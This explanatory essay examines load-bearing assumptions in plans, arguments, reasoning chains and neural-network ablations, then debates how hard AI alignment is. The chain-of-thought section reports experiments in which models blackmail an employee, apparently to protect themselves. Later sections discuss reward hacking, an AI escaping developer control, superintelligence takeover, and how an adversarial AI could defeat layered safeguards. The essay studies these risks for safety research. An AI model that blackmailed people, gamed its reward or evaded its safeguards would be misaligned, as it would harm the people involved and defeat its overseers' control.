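### Assumptions that a plan rests on

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. In a 2002 book of the same title, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and applied it to the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily rests.

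Dewar distinguished whether an assumption is load-bearing from how vulnerable it is, meaning how easily events could overturn it. Someone planning a romantic dinner assumes that their guest will be free. This assumption is load-bearing because the dinner can't happen if the guest is busy. It is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday.

Planners can respond with shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail, or with hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a mechanic is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour to lend theirs is a hedging action. The equivalents in a building would be strengthening a column and adding another one. A good hedge makes the assumption less load-bearing, so planners can't tell whether an assumption is load-bearing without knowing what fallbacks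 they have.

The 1993 report recommends imagining a plausible world in which an important assumption has failed. Planners who do this for only one assumption at a time can repeat the inspector's mistake. The dinner can still go ahead if either the car breaks down or the neighbour doesn't help, but not if both happen. A plan with 20 assumptions has 190 pairs of them, so it makes sense to start with pairs that a single event could cause to fail together.

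Dewar reports that the method typically uncovers one or two assumptions that planners hadn't noticed they were making. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturing company's plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. This evidence is anecdotal, and Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

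### Removing a premise from an argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods. Collier's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, objects that it barely defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research until one surpasses all of humanity. An earlier version of the review called this idea "load-bearing for everything that follows".

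Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), tested this claim by taking the premise away. Harms, who works at the institute that Yudkowsky founded, went through the book's main points and asked which of them need an intelligence explosion. Four seemed not to:

- superintelligence is possible
- its makers don't know how to give it the values they want
- they can't simply train it to be nice
- almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power

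The book also argues that humanity gets only one try. Harms guessed that Collier thought this point depended on an intelligence explosion, but argued that it doesn't, because a failure would be global, lethal and irreversible however gradually AI had developed. People who had to deflect an asteroid would likewise have only one attempt, even if they had launched many spacecraft before.

Collier agreed that the original wording was inaccurate and defended a narrower claim. The book sets out to show that everyone will definitely die, and Collier thinks this requires a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because otherwise people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Collier also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, since a takeover might need slow laboratory experiments and would depend on how people and other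 AI systems responded. Harms conceded that the book doesn't show that disaster is certain, and Collier accepts that the chance of it is unacceptably high.

Whether the premise is load-bearing therefore depends on how strong a conclusion it has to support. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, and that the risk of catastrophe is 90% with one and 30% without. The overall risk is then 60%. Someone who rules out the explosion is left with a 30% risk, so they can no longer say that catastrophe is more likely than not, but they can still say that the risk is far too high.

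Without the explosion, the argument also depends more on another premise, that lessons from weaker systems won't be enough to make the first dangerous one safe. Gillen's analogy of a ship that its builder can test only on a lake depends on the same premise. One participant in the discussion suggested that the premise could be true without a jump in ability, because an ordinary update might change how an AI encodes its thoughts and break the tools developers use to check them.

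Two premises can also rest on the same assumption, as two columns can share a footing. An intelligence explosion and a gradual loss of control both end badly only if developers have failed to give the AI good aims. Evidence that giving an AI good aims is easy would therefore weaken both routes to the conclusion. The exchange shows fairly clearly that the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't adequately support the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

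### Sentences in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much models depend on this text by cutting it short and making the model answer at once, and by inserting mistakes into it. When the text is cut short, the model can't adjust by writing more reasoning.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue instead. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. They then calculated

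importance = *D*KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

where *D*KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the model gets it right in 80% of continuations with the sentence. If it gets it right in 40% without the sentence, the importance is 0.38. If it still gets it right in 75%, the importance is only 0.007.

The team tested a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights on ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect when the model had to answer immediately, but plans and expressions of doubt had larger effects than calculations when it could continue. This makes sense because a model that has chosen a method will usually do the calculation eventually, even if someone deletes the first attempt.

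In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three and the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

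Replacing a sentence once can still underestimate its importance, since the model may make the same point again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts to measure the idea's resilience. The paper tested four models on a scenario in which an AI can blackmail an employee over an affair, apparently to protect itself.

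With single replacements, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the team looked only at runs where a sentence's idea had disappeared completely, plans had clearly larger effects. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, and they disappeared after one to four attempts.

The result for plans is partly a product of the method. A model that never writes down a plan to send a threatening email is unlikely to send one, so selecting runs without the plan also tends to select runs without blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection would normally exaggerate an effect. But it applies only to the written statements, since deleting a sentence doesn't remove whatever inside the model produced it.

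The effect of changing a reasoning step also depends on the replacement text. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, and these barely changed how often it happened. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overrode them, so a test that alters reasoning by hand can make a step look less important than it is.

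Sometimes no single sentence in a chain of thought carries much of the load. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that never mentioned it. They then copied more and more of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as the copied text got longer, usually without a large jump at any one sentence. Removing any one sentence would probably have had little effect, even though the sentences together changed the answer.

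The prompt can also change which reasoning steps matter. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examines reasoning from premises that contradict common knowledge. At first, the steps with the most influence were those that recalled facts or dealt with uncertainty. After a prompt asked the models to acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation steps had the most influence.

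### Parts of a network that compensate

In the networks behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure a layer's direct contribution to a word's score, which is like measuring the weight on a column. They can also ablate the layer (remove or disable it) and measure how far the score falls.

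In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared these measures in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts. They expected the score to fall by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, since later layers might also depend on that layer, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less.

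Later layers were compensating for the loss. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, sometimes contributed more after the team ablated an earlier one. Other layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. Near the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer there contributed 10 points to a word's score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small fall in the score doesn't show that a part is unimportant, because later layers may compensate most for the important parts.

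If one of three columns supporting 180 tonnes is removed, the other two must carry the whole load, so an engineer can calculate that each will carry 90 tonnes. The comparison with a building is incomplete because no such law applies to removing a component from a network. Later layers might make up for all of the loss, part of it or none, and researchers have to measure how much.

A small fall in the score after a part is removed doesn't prove that another part took over its work. An attention layer consists of units called heads. Suppose one head adds 10 points to a word's score, and another responds by subtracting 6. If someone ablates the first head, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. Nothing replaced the first head's contribution, though it looks as if the network repaired 60% of the damage. This is like removing a column from a building and finding that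 part of the weight has gone with it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights like this, which are already active before anyone removes a component. Its evidence includes a well-studied task in which a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Seven attention heads responded in the predicted pattern, and all of them were counterweights.

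Some heads do seem to be backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the same kind of task. The head normally adds 0.07 to the margin by which the model prefers the right name. When researchers removed the heads that contribute most to this margin, the backup's contribution tripled to 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero. If they had removed only the backup, they would have seen little effect and had little reason to think it mattered.

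Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information, one after another, from a model with 410 million weights. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, that suppression was almost gone, so reducing it further could compensate for little more.

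Bogdan and colleagues removed much larger groups. Their reasoning model has 1,920 attention heads. They suspected that the heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, which they called receiver heads, were especially important. They compared removing receiver heads with removing the same number of other heads, taken mostly from the same layers. The table gives the model's accuracy on 32 mathematics problems.

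| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads proved significantly more important only when the team removed 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's total. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered.

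### Making the claim testable

Anyone who calls a part load-bearing should specify what it supports, how it is removed and what may adjust afterwards. "This layer is load-bearing" could mean that the layer contributes a lot to the model's factual answers, or that those answers get much worse when researchers replace its output and let later layers respond. If a layer contributes 10 points but removing it lowers the score by only 3, the statement is true in the first sense and largely false in the second.

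Which parts of a model can adjust to an ablation depends partly on how much time there is. While the model is producing one word, only its later layers can respond. Over a whole answer, it can also write new sentences, and if developers train it further, all of its weights can change. Fine-tuning, for example, seems to have created new routes around the weights that Wei and colleagues froze. A component that is essential to a model now can therefore become dispensable after more training.

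A claim that a part is not load-bearing needs the same details, plus the number of parts that can be removed together. Suppose developers find that a model stays safe when they switch off any one of three safeguards. It may still fail suddenly when they switch off a second.

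## How "hard" alignment is: proofs, steam engines and rockets

Computer scientists call a problem hard if they have good reason to think that no method solves every case of it quickly. In ordinary speech, a task is hard if it takes a lot of work or if people are likely to fail at it. Writers on alignment use the word in both senses, and can switch from one to the other within an argument. Suppose a mathematician proves that no program can check every possible AI for safety. Developers can't learn from this proof how many years they would need to make one AI safe, or how likely they are to fail.

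### Hard in the worst case

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. A host might want to invite Ann or Bob, for instance, but not both Bob and Carol. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Most computer scientists expect that no method is fast for every problem of this kind. Proving this would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

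Yet chip designers routinely use programs called solvers on satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. In these problems, one choice often forces many others, and a solver that reaches a dead end can identify the few choices that caused it and avoid that combination from then on. The same programs can fail on much smaller problems. Asking whether 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, takes only 380 variables. The answer is obviously no, but the method most solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. Worst-case complexity theory describes the hardest problems of each size, which may be very different from the ones people need to solve.

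To show that a new problem is hard in this sense, computer scientists use a reduction, which translates every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one, so the new problem is at least as hard. Translating alignment into satisfiability would show only that alignment is no harder than satisfiability. Translating satisfiability into alignment would show that some alignment problems are hard, but they might be contrived ones that no developer would face.

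### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no method solves every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any behavior that some programs have and others don't.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to AI. Suppose a verifier could read any AI's code and report whether the AI always behaves as intended. Someone could then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the report is "aligned", and behaves as intended if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about this AI either way, so it can't exist.

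In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used a reduction from Turing's halting problem to draw a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe. If you add an unsafe action to the end of any program, the combined program does something unsafe only if the original one stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore also reveal whether any program stops.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers need to check particular programs, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also cautions that Rice's theorem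 doesn't rule out an answer for a given function.

*Design, Implement and Verify* makes the same point with a calculator. Someone could write an adding program whose answer is one too low if another program stops within a certain number of steps. To know whether the adding program is always correct, we would have to know whether the other program runs forever. But nobody building a calculator needs to classify programs like that, because they only need one program that adds.

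A checker can also approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and otherwise return no answer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. It implies only that a checker that always finishes will fail to approve some safe programs, which is acceptable if developers can rewrite a program until it passes.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its reasoning, so checking it would mean checking all of them. CSER replied that developers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, run any program, but people have reasons for the ones they choose, and nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

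This answers the impossibility claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify the AI systems that developers build. Engineers who verify software usually write it with verification in mind, whereas training produces a network's weights without that aim. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always stop. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always produces an output. If its input is *L* bits long, a computer could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs, which makes alignment decidable. Testing them all is impractical, because even an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Developers make an agent by running the network in a loop, which may never end, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps.

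Their more practical suggestion is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system is then aligned by definition, but only according to the judge, and someone still has to write a judge that recognises every harmful output. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), states that making alignment decidable does not make an AI aligned.

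Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that undecidability returns once an AI can modify itself. It may be possible to check a fixed, finite system, though this could take an impractical amount of computation. But no program can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow AI, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate of safety. Supervision by a second AI doesn't help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

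Like Rice's theorem, this result covers arbitrary systems and arbitrary changes, but developers could build an AI that installs a change only if it comes with a proof that the change preserves safety. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so the checker could be far simpler than the AI. Gumbau Mezquita discusses methods of this kind but says they sacrifice generality. That is partly a matter of definition, since the paper defines a general AI as one capable of open-ended self-modification. The more serious obstacle is practical, because somebody has to define "safe" precisely enough to prove things about it and then find the proofs.

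### Agreement between people and machines

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), which first appeared as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), models *N* agents, some human and some artificial, that have to agree about *M* objectives. For each objective, every agent has its own initial beliefs about which of *D* possible states the world is in. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by at most *ε*, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*.

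Nayebi's most general result is that in some cases the agents must exchange at least

Ω(*MN*² log(1/*ε*)) bits

where Ω means "at least in proportion to". Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The result holds even if the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors. Nayebi argues that real agents can only do worse, and that encoding all human values is therefore "inherently intractable".

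The formula supports that conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous. The table sets the unknown constant of proportionality to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Objectives, *M* | Agents, *N* | Tolerance, *ε* | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 0.001 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 0.001 | 2.5 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 0.001 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 0.000001 | 20 million |

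Twenty million bits is 2.5 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The minimum becomes impractical if every state of the world needs its own objective, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe them.

A stronger bound includes *D* as an additional factor. If 100 yes-or-no features describe the state of the world, *D* is 2¹⁰⁰, and even two agents with one objective and moderately different initial beliefs might need to exchange more than 10²⁹ bits. But this bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs by a limited amount and the agents first construct a shared set of initial beliefs in a particular way. It also requires that the agents' initial knowledge be arranged in a specific way.

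Both bounds apply to ideal agents facing the worst possible problems. They show that some objectives and initial beliefs require this much communication, but human values may not. People agree about a great deal, and a language model learns much about people from its training text before anyone tries to align it. The real problem may therefore have structure that makes it much easier, as chip-design problems do.

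Nayebi gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power, a single objective and loose tolerances would need around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper limit on the number of steps one algorithm needs. That algorithm may be useless in practice, but a better one could be much faster.

Nayebi's result about rare events leads to a clearer practical recommendation, which is to test the most dangerous situations deliberately. Agents that learn by random sampling are unlikely to find a dangerous state that comes up once in a million samples until they have drawn about a million. With exponentially many states, such dangers can be too rare for any feasible amount of sampling to reveal. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose, is inevitable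 somewhere in a large enough space. Deliberate testing may work when people can guess where the danger lies.

Alignment also requires more than agreement. The model includes no agent that misreports its beliefs, and it doesn't cover whether an AI that agrees with people about an objective will pursue it. Nayebi's bounds are best read as a reason to align AI systems to a small set of objectives, and Nayebi later proposed such a set for corrigibility.

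### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted a diagram of how hard different people expect alignment to be. Its scale runs from trivial through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to impossible. Anthropic doesn't claim to know where alignment belongs on this scale. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a research programme meant to cover everything from scenarios where safety is easy to ones where it is extremely difficult.

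P versus NP is on the scale because mathematicians have found it so hard to settle, not because satisfiability takes computers a long time to solve. "Alignment is as hard as P versus NP" therefore means that alignment may need a rare conceptual breakthrough, though readers could easily mistake it for a claim about computational complexity.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to put numbers on the scale using estimates made by chatbots.

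| Task | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years |

By this measure, P versus NP has so far taken less work than steam-engine safety did. Even the essay's highest projection for the total work P versus NP will take, 60,000 person-years, is far below Apollo's total. The essay concludes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on new ideas that money and staff can't reliably produce. Placing alignment beyond Apollo requires believing that most current research won't help with superintelligence and that few people, if any, are working on the missing idea. The essay calls both doubtful and places alignment between the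 steam engine and Apollo, with perhaps 10% to 20% of the work complete.

The estimates aren't precise enough to support much of this. At least two-thirds of the steam-engine total is the work of boiler inspectors, who mostly enforced safety rules rather than discovering them. Without the inspectors, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, which alignment research may already have passed. The rocket figure, by contrast, includes all of rocketry, not just safety.

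Unsolved problems are also unreliable measures of difficulty. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, so anyone who compares alignment to a particular problem should check that it is still open. The essay treated P versus NP as open when it was published. Even if a problem is still open, the person-years mathematicians have spent on it may be a poor guide to how much longer it will take when AI systems do much of the work. The essay similarly argues that trustworthy AI systems might add millions of person-years of alignment research in a few years. People would still have to supervise and check that work.

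Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses Olah's scale to argue that recent successes don't settle how hard alignment is. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers current language models fairly well aligned. If developers only have to find easily detected bad behaviour and train it away, alignment is at most a steam-engine problem, and Hubinger expects them to solve it. But Hubinger thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP.

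Hubinger's reason is that developers have so far met only the easy versions of these problems. They can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which they may be unable to do once models are much more capable than people. The misaligned models they have found were easy to catch, partly because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. Developers have also done little training on long tasks such as running a business, which could reward a model for gaining money and influence. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this last danger a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic, and still considers it the most worrying.

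### Effort and the number of attempts

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a January 2026 reply to Hubinger, argues that even this level of difficulty would probably be fatal. It gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam engines had pumped water and never needed brakes, so Cugnot didn't fit any, and the vehicle is said to have crashed into a wall. The reply asks readers to imagine building such a vehicle in 1765 when any serious mistake would kill them. In its AI scenario, developers align one system and then scale it up to superintelligence. Their methods fail because of problems they could have fixed with a little tinkering, but by then the AI has escaped their control.

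Commenters objected that Olah's scale surely includes this kind of difficulty already. They argued that alignment isn't a steam-engine problem if developers have to get everything right on the first attempt. One commenter noted that the comparison could mean either that alignment takes as much total effort as the steam engine did or that its safety problems resemble those of steam engines. The reply to Hubinger is reasonable on the first reading, because the same amount of work can carry very different risks. On the second reading, its title contradicts itself, since inventors improved steam engines by building them, watching them fail and building better ones.

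The risk of failing at a task depends on how many attempts are allowed, as well as on how hard the task is. Suppose each attempt takes a year and succeeds 30% of the time. Someone who can keep trying will need a little over three years on average, and has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Someone who gets only one attempt at the same task has a 70% chance of failing.

Whether AI developers get more than one attempt depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems. Another commenter pointed out that developers will train many smaller versions before a superintelligence, so the possibility of a new flaw at any step isn't reason enough to expect a fatal one at the last step. The reply suggests that a superintelligence would be clever enough to pass the tests that caught earlier systems. That is a real possibility, but it doesn't show that failure is likely.

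Hubinger accepts that developers may have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they design a training process they trust even though they can't reliably evaluate the result. To prepare, they could try the process on models they have deliberately misaligned, because they already know what an evaluation of those models should find. This is like the accelerated rust tests suggested for Gillen's ship. It gives developers more attempts if the deliberate flaws resemble the ones that would arise naturally.

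### Aiming a rocket without Newton's laws

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world where people work on rockets but have no equivalent of Newton's mechanics. A researcher wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. A sceptic thinks this has little to do with real rockets and expects the engineers to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and steering. The cannonball stands for the simplified mathematical problems that Yudkowsky's institute was studying, and the missing mechanics stand for a theory of how intelligent systems pursue goals.

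The physics in the example is sound. The Moon moves at about one kilometre per second, so it travels about 265,000 kilometres during a three-day flight. A rocket aimed at where the Moon was at launch would miss it by roughly that distance even if it flew in a straight line, and gravity also bends its path. Better engines or stronger metal wouldn't fix this.

In this dialogue, the difficulty comes from a lack of understanding. The rocket isn't trying to go elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't depend on a hostile AI. It also doesn't depend on having only one attempt, since people without the right theory could miss the Moon many times.

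The dialogue persuades partly because its readers already know Newton's laws and can see that the researcher is right. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI. Norton's point about hindsight applies here too. The steam engine shows that theory doesn't have to come first, because engineers used steam pumps for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines in 1824. The dialogue explains clearly what a missing theory would mean, but it doesn't show that alignment lacks one. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suspects that it mostly doesn't, because safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions and fixing failures one by one. It allows, though, that alignment might need a new science, as steam safety came to need thermodynamics.

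### Probes, reactors and computer security

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. These comparisons support different claims, so evidence against one may not affect the others.

| Source | Feature | Counterpart in AI | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space probe | no repair after launch | an AI that people can no longer correct | developers get one attempt |
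| Nuclear reactor | narrow margins and fast growth | AI that speeds up AI research | a small error can outrun any response |
| Computer security | an adversary who looks for flaws | an AI, or a person, who works against the safeguards | rare flaws matter as much as common ones |

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported the thrusters' effect in imperial units and another team's software expected metric. On Earth, anyone who noticed the mistake could have fixed it easily. The loss illustrates the argument about steam engines well, because a simple error was enough to destroy the probe once it was out of reach.

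But engineers often repair probes by radio. In 2024 they restored the signal from Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometres away, by moving part of its software out of a failed memory chip. They could do this because the probe was still receiving and following commands. For an AI, the equivalent of the radio link is corrigibility, so the claim that nobody can fix an AI after launch assumes that it will stop accepting correction. A correction can also break the link. In 1982 controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty update that overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, and they never regained contact.

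Critics also doubt that AI development will have a single moment comparable to a rocket launch. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no single "AGI moment", because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others and the economy will adopt them unevenly. In a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader argues that progress has been extremely smooth and that people can use today's well-aligned models to monitor the next generation. These are good reasons to expect some useful practice, but they don't show that the failures of weak systems will reveal everything that could go wrong with a system able to take control. Collier and Harms argued over this point.

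The reactor comparison is about speed. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes, the power is steady when *k* is 1 and grows when *k* is larger. In uranium-235, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, typically after several seconds. While *k* stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't keep growing without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly. At 1.001, the power nearly triples in about a minute. At 1.01, the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and the power can grow thirtyfold or more in a second. A change of less than 1% in *k* therefore determines whether operators have time to respond.

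In AI, the counterpart of *k* would be how much further progress each advance makes possible by speeding up research. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, and nobody has shown that AI has a narrow threshold like a reactor's. The supply of chips, the time that experiments take, or other limits may also slow progress. Reactor designers deliberately build in a similar limit by choosing designs in which the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up. The comparison points to a quantity worth measuring, but it is weak evidence that AI progress will run away.

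In computer security, there is also someone looking for mistakes. If a program fails on one input in a trillion and its users enter a million random inputs a day, they will come across the flaw about once in 2,700 years. An attacker who can read the code may find it in an afternoon. Similarly, a language model in a "safety basin" stays safe after large random changes to its weights, but not after a tiny change in the wrong direction.

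This comparison is easy to justify for outside attackers, since people already search for prompts that get around a model's refusals. It applies to the AI itself only if the AI has a reason to defeat its safeguards, and an AI with the aims its developers intended may have none. The comparison therefore can't show that an AI will be misaligned, though it shows why a misaligned one would be hard to contain. However, even an AI without hostile intentions can find flaws, because training that rewards a high score can lead it to ways of getting the score without doing the task.

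*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* accepts that people would lose to a far more intelligent opponent, and concludes that they must prevent such an opponent from arising. It expects that work to be more like nuclear or air safety than cryptography. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also recommends defence in depth, with several imperfect safeguards that cover one another's gaps.

How well layered safeguards work depends on whether there is an adversary. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. An AI that knows the safeguards' weaknesses could choose such an action every time.

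## Whether alignment arguments should use metaphors at all

Some alignment researchers want to keep metaphors and suggestive names out of arguments about AI. Others think such a young field needs them. The two sides disagree about whether particular arguments depend on these terms and how strongly the terms influence the people who use them. Psychologists have tested this influence, mostly with metaphors for crime.

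### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked AI researchers for giving their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Programmers usually benefit from naming a piece of code after its purpose. If part of a payroll program is called COMPUTE-TAX, anyone can check whether it computes the tax. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so a researcher who used the name UNDERSTAND was assuming what they still had to show. McDermott suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it implemented part of understanding. Another option was a literal name, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

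Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper notes that McDermott admitted to the same mistakes. McDermott had helped design Conniver, a programming language with a feature called "contexts", which were just multiple databases. The name made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. McDermott also expected that people in other fields had equally bad faults.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived McDermott's phrase for such names and listed "the lure of wishful mnemonics" among common fallacies about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), she recommends more precise, deflationary language so that people don't deceive themselves about what AI can do.

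In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's criticism to his own field. His long list of suspect terms includes "agent", "reward", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure". People may call a network an agent only because they trained it with reinforcement learning, but the word suggests that the network has a will of its own. Similarly, a "discount rate" is a number that makes later rewards count for less during training, but the term can suggest that the trained system will care less about the distant future, which doesn't follow.

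Turner accepts that some of these terms are useful and that researchers need them to communicate, but recommends replacing them at least in private thought. Turner also believes that much of the case for expecting AI accidents consists of subtle word games.

Many of the researchers who replied agreed that the terms are suggestive, but several rejected the claim about word games. One pointed out that a word can be misleading even though the argument would work just as well without it. Another said that technical users learn to detach a term from its everyday sense. When statisticians say "expectation", they mean a weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and it would be tedious to explain this every time. This commenter wanted people to scrutinize arguments instead of language. If someone uses a loaded term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can spell out what the term means and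 point to the faulty step.

This defence works well for "expectation" because statisticians share an exact definition of it, and it also works for some alignment terms. *Red-teaming AI-safety concepts that rely on science metaphors* criticizes the distinction between outer and inner alignment because people explain it by analogy with evolution, and nobody knows what evolution's goals are. An alignment researcher replied with definitions that don't mention evolution. Outer alignment means that the loss describes what developers want, and inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that loss. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on the analogy. But researchers have no agreed definition of "agent" or "optimization pressure", so it is harder to tell whether someone is using these terms without their everyday meanings.

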